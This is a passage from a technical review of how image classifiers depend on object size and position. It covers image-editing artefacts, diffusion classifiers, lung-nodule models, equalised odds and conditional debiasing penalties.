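Every edit that moves or resizes an object also changes other properties of the image. Pasting an object can leave a visible edge, especially around a rectangular crop. A rectangular crop also includes some of the object's original surroundings, which may help the classifier. Fatima and colleagues repeated their experiment with objects cut out along automatically generated masks. For another ResNet-50, accuracy on centered 112-pixel objects against random backgrounds fell from 55.85% with rectangular crops to 31.34% with masks. They attribute the difference mainly to inaccurate masks for small and thin objects, but the loss of the original surroundings may also contribute.

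Yung and colleagues note that other researchers have successfully trained networks on pasted pictures, which suggests to them that the artefacts may not matter much. But those networks could adapt to the artefacts during training, and most of the networks under test had no such opportunity. A direct check is to cut out an object and paste it back at its original size and position. Any change in the score is then due to the editing.

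The hole left by erasing the original object can also affect the results. Bersch and colleagues filled the holes under human supervision because automatic filling often produced repeated textures, implausible structures or remains of the object. In Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, most of the original objects were central, so an object pasted in the centre often covers the filled area, while one pasted in a corner leaves it exposed. Part of the difference in results between centre and corner could therefore come from traces of the erased object or flaws in the filling.

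Shrinking an object also removes detail. A dog's head that is 112 pixels wide may show its eyes and fur clearly, but at 56 pixels wide it has only a quarter as many pixels. A distant dog in a real photograph also has few pixels, so the loss is only partly an artefact. To measure how much of the effect of size comes from lost detail, a researcher could shrink the object to 56 pixels, enlarge it to 112 again and compare the classifier's results on this blurred version and the sharp original. Enlarging a small object has the opposite problem, because it leaves the object blurrier than a real close-up.

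Finally, the edited scene may be implausible. A bus shrunk and pasted in the middle of the road lacks the haze of a distant bus, and its shadow and perspective may be wrong. Bersch and colleagues measured how one kind of implausibility affects accuracy by pasting objects into scenes that were increasingly unrelated to them. For 35 networks, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower in the least related scenes than in the most related ones. The decline remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for how visible its edges were. For some backgrounds, though, more often those with human-related surroundings, accuracy rose as the scene became less related.

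Image-editing models can produce more natural results but may change the wrong part of the image. When Penzel and Denzler asked such a model to change only the brightness of the background, it sometimes changed the animal's fur instead, and once replaced the animal. They switched to a simple mathematical filter that brightens or darkens pixels near the edges.

### Comparison with tests on existing photographs

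Effects of size were widespread in both the observational tests and the experiments. In the tests on MS COCO, scores depended on object area for most classes, and in the experiments, smaller objects lowered the accuracy of nearly every network. But the observational tests examined the scores of ML-GCN and SRN, while most of the experiments measured the accuracy of other networks.

A classifier's score may be statistically dependent on an object's size or position in photographs, yet not change when an experiment resizes or moves the object. For example, enlarging a bus without hiding the road doesn't change the score of a network that responds only to the road. Moving an object upwards without resizing it doesn't change the score if vertical position is related to the score only through size.

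An experiment may also show an effect that a test on existing photographs misses. People rarely photograph a toyshop so that it fills only a sixteenth of the picture. A classifier might fail completely at that size, but the test can't detect this without such examples. Effects can cancel out in photographs, for instance when large objects are easier to recognise but hide a helpful background. An experiment on a plain background would remove the second effect and reveal the first.

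Like the paired mirror test, experiments that move or resize objects compare each object with itself, which makes them more sensitive when photographs are scarce. Suppose that halving a toaster's area lowers its score by 0.05 on average, that this drop has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pictures, and that the scores of different toasters of the same size have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 74 toasters, a paired test at the 0.001 level would detect the effect about 80% of the time. Comparing 37 photographs of large toasters with 37 of toasters half that size would detect it only about 1% of the time.

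MS COCO would allow a direct comparison, because its masks let researchers cut objects out of the same photographs that the observational tests used. A researcher could record the classifier's score for each original photograph, then resize the object in steps and record the new scores. If area and score were related across the originals but resizing had little effect, confounding would probably explain the relationship, provided that pasting the object back unchanged left the score about the same.

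## When dependence on size or position is a shortcut

A classifier whose score changes with an object's size hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. There are three common explanations for such a result:

- A larger object gives more visible evidence of what it is.
- A small or off-centre object leaves the classifier to lean on the background.
- Size or position itself predicts the label in the training data, and the classifier has learned to use it as a cue.

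Size or position is itself the shortcut only if the classifier uses it as a cue. Relying on the background can also be a shortcut, but that shortcut uses context, and changing the sizes of the training objects may not fix it. A good classifier should respond to visible evidence.

### A sound classifier can fail the test

Suppose a classifier looks for a bus in small patches of the picture and adds up the evidence in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a bus. By Bayes' rule, adding is correct if the patches provide independent evidence. If the classifier starts at −2 and each visible patch of a bus adds 0.5, its score for a bus with n visible patches is

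S = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 0.5n)).

Two patches give a probability of 0.27 and eight give 0.88. Both pictures have the label "bus", so the score depends on area given the label, and a test with enough pictures will detect this. The score depends on area only because more patches provide more evidence of a bus.

By contrast, a classifier that has learned that buses tend to be large adds 0.5 for every patch that any object covers. The table assumes that the sound classifier subtracts 0.5 for each patch of a computer mouse.

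| Object | Visible patches | "Bus" score, sound classifier | "Bus" score, size-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| bus | 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| computer mouse | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| computer mouse | 8 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

A test that uses only pictures of buses cannot distinguish the two classifiers, but a test that includes pictures of mice can, because a larger mouse lowers the sound classifier's "bus" score and raises the other's.

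### Evidence that tells the explanations apart

Four further checks help to identify the cause. The table shows what each explanation predicts when it is the only one at work.

| Check | More visible evidence | Leaning on background | Size as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does size predict the label in the training data? | not necessarily | not necessarily | yes |
| Does the "bus" score rise with the size of another object? | no | no, unless that object hides misleading background | yes |
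| What remains of the score without the bus? | little | much of it | little, unless the hole reveals the size |
| Does the effect survive retraining on balanced sizes? | yes | usually | no |

A researcher can first measure how accurately a simple rule predicts the class from object area alone. In multi-label data, the rule has to use the areas of whatever objects are in view, not just those of the class being predicted. If size doesn't predict the label, training gave the network no reason to use it, although a pre-trained network may have learned the association from earlier data. Even if size does predict the label, the network may not use it.

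Replacing the bus with another object of the same size is more direct. With a softmax classifier, the researcher should compare the raw output for "bus", because the new object also affects the softmax score.

Erasing the bus tests whether the background alone is enough to keep the classifier's score for "bus" high. It doesn't measure how much the background matters when the bus is there. On ImageNet scenes, replacing the background hurt recognition most when the pasted object was small, as would be expected if classifiers relied on context.

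Retraining is the most demanding check and the easiest to misread. If the new training set contains more small objects, the network may get better at recognising them, which would shrink the effect of visible evidence as well as that of the shortcut. It is better to keep the overall mix of sizes and break only the link between size and class, so that buses and mice are large equally often. The comparison network should be trained on the same number of pictures with the link intact. Skin-lesion researchers made a similar comparison when they trained one network with coloured patches and one without.

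All four checks also work for position. A classifier may give kites a higher score near the top of the picture because training photographs show them there, or a lower score at the edge because the frame cuts them off. These explanations can occur together, so a check may remove only part of an effect.

### Diffusion classifiers favour large regions

When a diffusion model is used as a classifier, the scoring rule may explain why object size matters. A diffusion model learns to remove noise so that it can generate pictures from text. To classify a picture, one adds noise to it, has the model predict that noise under each candidate caption, and chooses the caption with the smallest total squared error. The total is summed over all positions in a compressed version of the picture, so a large region contributes more terms than a small one.

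Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, measured the consequences using Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, as the classifier. They used 12,780 samples from a collection of scenes with two to five objects, one clearly larger than the others. The classifier had to pick the correct caption over one with a single wrong object. In the easy condition, the wrong caption changed the largest object, which the correct caption named first. In the hard condition, the wrong caption changed a smaller object, and the correct caption named the largest one last. For comparison, they also tested OpenCLIP, a CLIP network with the same text encoder.

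| Classifier | Largest object changed | Smaller object changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 95.3% | 58.5% | 36.8 points |
| OpenCLIP | 99.7% | 76.8% | 22.9 points |

Guessing between two captions would give 50%, so the diffusion classifier did little better than chance in the hard condition.

A calculation shows how the sum could cause this. Suppose a wrong word raises the error by 0.1 for each percent of the picture that the object covers, while unrelated differences between the two captions have a standard deviation of 1. If the object covers 40% of the picture, the wrong word adds 4 and the right caption nearly always wins, but if it covers 4%, the wrong word adds 0.4 and the right caption wins only 66% of the time. This fits Fathi and colleagues' maps of the error. The error was concentrated on the changed object, as it should be, but a large fork elsewhere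 in the scene contributed enough error to make the wrong caption competitive.

The two conditions differ in word order as well as size. To separate the two effects, Fathi and colleagues compared the error in the largest object's region with the average error in the other objects' regions, using only correct captions. The ratio was almost the same whether the caption named the largest object first or last, so they attribute the gap in accuracy to size. This is reasonable evidence, but the ratio measures where the error falls, not which caption scores better. Varying word order and the changed object separately would test the claim directly. OpenCLIP, which doesn't sum reconstruction errors, also lost 23 points, so the scoring rule probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

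The same rule gives weight to large backgrounds. On pictures from 20 ImageNet classes, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.8% when the background's colour conflicted with the original, and to 72.4% when its texture conflicted. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1%, respectively. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was only 81.3%, while OpenCLIP's was 97.1%. Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator with a different design, was a much weaker classifier but showed the same pattern for object size, with 75.6% accuracy in the easy condition and 48.2% in the hard one.

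This mechanism doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. The small objects are clearly visible, and size needn't predict anything in the training data, so balancing object sizes there might not remove the effect. Summing over positions resembles what the sound classifier does with its patches, but that classifier's sum is correct because its patches provide independent evidence, whereas errors at neighbouring positions are probably correlated. Averaging the error within each object before adding would be a better remedy to try.

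### Lung nodules, where size predicts the label

In medicine, size can predict the label for good reasons. Lung nodules are small growths that show up on CT scans, and large ones are more often malignant. Baltatzis, Bintsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Pitfalls of Sample Selection*, studied a public collection of more than 1,000 scans in which four radiologists had rated how likely each nodule was to be malignant. They selected nodules in two ways, once using the median rating and once using the mean.

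| Method | Accuracy, median ratings | Accuracy, mean ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the annotated diameter | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Threshold on a network's estimate of the diameter | 84.4% | 81.6% |
| Networks trained to recognise malignancy | 85.7% to 90.9% | 81.9% to 84.4% |

On the second selection, eight versions of the malignancy networks were about as accurate as measuring nodule size alone. Baltatzis and colleagues conclude that the networks are severely biased towards associating large nodules with malignancy and seem to miss other signs, such as texture. The accuracies make this plausible but don't prove it, because two methods can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Comparing the two methods' answers for each nodule would be more informative.

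Another approach is to match the classes by size, so that size can't help the classifier. Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, tested a deep network on 49 malignant nodules (median diameter 11.4 mm) and 359 benign ones (median 6.4 mm). They then selected 47 of each with matching sizes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random malignant nodule gets a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. They also tested the Brock model, a risk formula that doctors use.

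| Model | Correlation of score with size | AUC, all nodules | AUC, matched sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Brock model | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The two models looked about equally good until the nodules were matched for size. The Brock model then did little better than guessing, while the network must have been using something in addition to size. The estimates are rough because they come from 94 nodules, and the 95% interval for the network's AUC runs from 0.69 to 0.88.

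The correlation with size isn't enough to judge how much a model needs size. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.50 for another nodule model, close to the deep network's, but that model's AUC remained stable across diameter ranges. Both correlations were also calculated over malignant and benign nodules together, so part of each may come from the link between size and malignancy.

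Whether size is a shortcut here depends on where the labels come from and where doctors will use the model. A network that relies on size will keep working in clinics where large nodules are more often malignant. But most labels in the public collection are radiologists' opinions rather than results from tissue samples. A network trained on them may have learned how much weight radiologists give to size, which isn't quite the same as how strongly size indicates cancer.

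### The same condition as a standard of fairness

The within-label criterion also arose in research on fairness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* defines equalised odds, also known as separation, as independence of the prediction and a protected attribute given the true outcome. The tests on photographs examine this condition with object size in place of the protected attribute. For yes-or-no predictions, it means that small and large objects have the same rate of correct detections and the same rate of false alarms. If a score satisfies the condition, so does every decision made by comparing the score with a fixed threshold.

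In multi-label data, where only pictures with a bus are informative, a size test compares detection rates and ignores false alarms. Requiring only that detection rates be equal across sizes is a weaker condition, which the fairness literature calls equal opportunity.

A stricter standard, demographic parity, requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* objects that this rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the attribute and outcome are related. For example, if buses usually appear larger than mice in photographs, parity would forbid a perfect bus classifier. Equalised odds permits it because a perfect classifier gives the same score to every image with the same label.

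If a bus classifier is calibrated, 30% of the pictures it gives a score of 0.3 show a bus. The same paper cites a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that an imperfect classifier calibrated within each group generally doesn't satisfy equalised odds. A classifier like the one that adds up patches can be calibrated for both small and large objects and still violate equalised odds, because it can be more certain about larger objects.

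The fairness paper also shows how to repair a trained classifier by using different thresholds, some of them randomised, for different groups. For object size, this would require measuring the object before classifying it. Training the network to satisfy the condition avoids this step.

### Penalising dependence during training

Debiasing methods add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with the dependence between an unwanted feature and the network's output or internal features. In the adversarial version, a second network is trained to predict the unwanted feature, and the first is trained to make this difficult. Most earlier methods penalised any dependence. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) penalises only dependence among images with the same label.

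Their argument applies when a signal G, such as an animal's shape, determines the label, and the feature X is related to G only because of how someone collected the training pictures. In the linear case,

Y = ζG and X = αG + βN,

where N is unrelated to G. A perfect classifier returns S = Y, so its covariance with the feature is

Cov(S, X) = ζα Var(G).

This isn't zero in biased data, so an unconditional penalty punishes the perfect classifier. Removing the part that the label explains gives

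Cov(S, X) − Cov(S, Y) Cov(Y, X) / Var(Y) = ζα Var(G) − ζα Var(G) = 0,

and the conditional penalty leaves the perfect classifier alone.

The proof assumes that the network can recover the signal from every picture. A distant bus that appears as a few blurred pixels violates this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover cases where size limits the visible evidence. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues also exclude features that influence the label itself. Their example is a system that predicts absence from work, where sex can affect absence through pregnancy. Nodule size is a similar case if radiologists consider it when choosing their ratings.

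The method was tested on tiny pictures of crosses and squares. In all 600 training pictures, crosses were green and squares were violet, but in the test pictures colour and shape were unrelated. The table gives each method's average test accuracy over 100 runs.

| Label to predict | No penalty | Four earlier methods | Three conditional penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 81.9% | 73.6% to 77.1% | 84.0% to 85.4% |
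| Colour | 79.1% | 75.0% to 83.7% | 86.7% to 87.1% |

To check that conditioning was responsible, they also trained with unconditional versions of their own penalties. With HSIC, conditioning on the label raised accuracy from 74.4% to 84.6% for shape and from 59.0% to 86.8% for colour. However, they chose the training settings using unbiased validation images, which someone with only biased data wouldn't have.

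The gains were smaller on photographs of cats and dogs with an artificial link between species and fur colour. The conditional penalty was the most accurate method in seven of eight partly biased training sets, but it beat ordinary training by at most 1.8 percentage points, and each figure is an average of only three runs. When fur colour and species matched perfectly, no method exceeded 63% accuracy, because the labels fitted both equally well.

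The penalty didn't reliably produce the intended independence. For shape, none of the 300 runs with a conditional penalty satisfied equalised odds on the test pictures at the 0.01 level, according to HSIC, RCoT or partial correlation. For colour, nearly all of them did, but so did nearly all runs without a penalty. Reducing dependence can evidently improve accuracy even when the remaining dependence is easy to detect, so passing or failing the test is a poor measure of whether debiasing helped.

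### Removing a shortcut through position

In *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate the vertical position of a simple shape, with its horizontal position as the shortcut. In the training pictures, the horizontal position was closely related to the correct answer, while random shifts made the visible vertical position less reliable. An ordinary network therefore learned to use the horizontal position, and its error rose on new pictures where that position and the correct answer were unrelated.

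Their penalty, CIRCE, is designed for continuous labels like this one. It rests on a characterisation of conditional independence. The network's features φ are independent of X given Y exactly when

E[g(φ) · (h(X, Y) − E[h(X, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all suitable functions g and h. The bracket contains what remains of h after subtracting its average for each label. Any part of g(φ) that depends only on the label therefore cancels in the expectation, and there is no need to subtract it separately. This matters because the network's features change at every training step, whereas X and Y don't. CIRCE fits the averages for X once, before training, and earlier penalties had to fit new ones for every small batch of pictures.

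CIRCE did about as well on the new pictures as a penalty based on the generalised covariance measure when the relation between the two positions was linear. When the relation was curved, CIRCE did best and the covariance penalty did poorly. The horizontal position was then Y + αξ², where ξ is symmetric noise, but the covariance penalty used only the residual ξ. The covariance of ξ and ξ² is E[ξ³], which is zero because the noise is symmetric, so a network could use the horizontal position without incurring the penalty.

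Removing the dependence made predictions worse on data like the training data. In one simulation, CIRCE almost eliminated the response to the unwanted variable but raised the mean squared error from 0.0002 to 0.197. Two competing penalties raised the error by nearly the same amount. This increase is harmless if the relation between the unwanted variable and the target will disappear in use, because the original model's error would then rise anyway.

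### The cost when size carries real evidence

If larger objects show more evidence of their class, even the best possible classifier will be less accurate on smaller ones. Suppose buses and other objects are equally common at every size, and each visible patch shifts the log-odds toward the correct answer by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier is then right for 76% of objects with two visible patches and 92% of those with eight.

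Equalised odds requires the same detection and false alarm rates for both sizes. No classifier can exceed 76% accuracy on the small objects, because the pictures don't contain enough evidence to do better. To comply without doing worse on small objects, a classifier must discard evidence from the large ones until its accuracy on them is also 76%. If both sizes are equally common, this lowers overall accuracy from 84% to 76% without improving accuracy on small objects.

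A penalty on size is therefore worth trying when the checks suggest that the classifier uses size itself as a cue, as with insects that people always photograph from close up. If the checks suggest that it relies on the background, a size penalty may not change that, and varying the backgrounds is a more direct remedy. If they suggest that size matters because larger objects show more detail, sharper pictures or better recognition of small objects can reduce the dependence without making the classifier worse on large ones.
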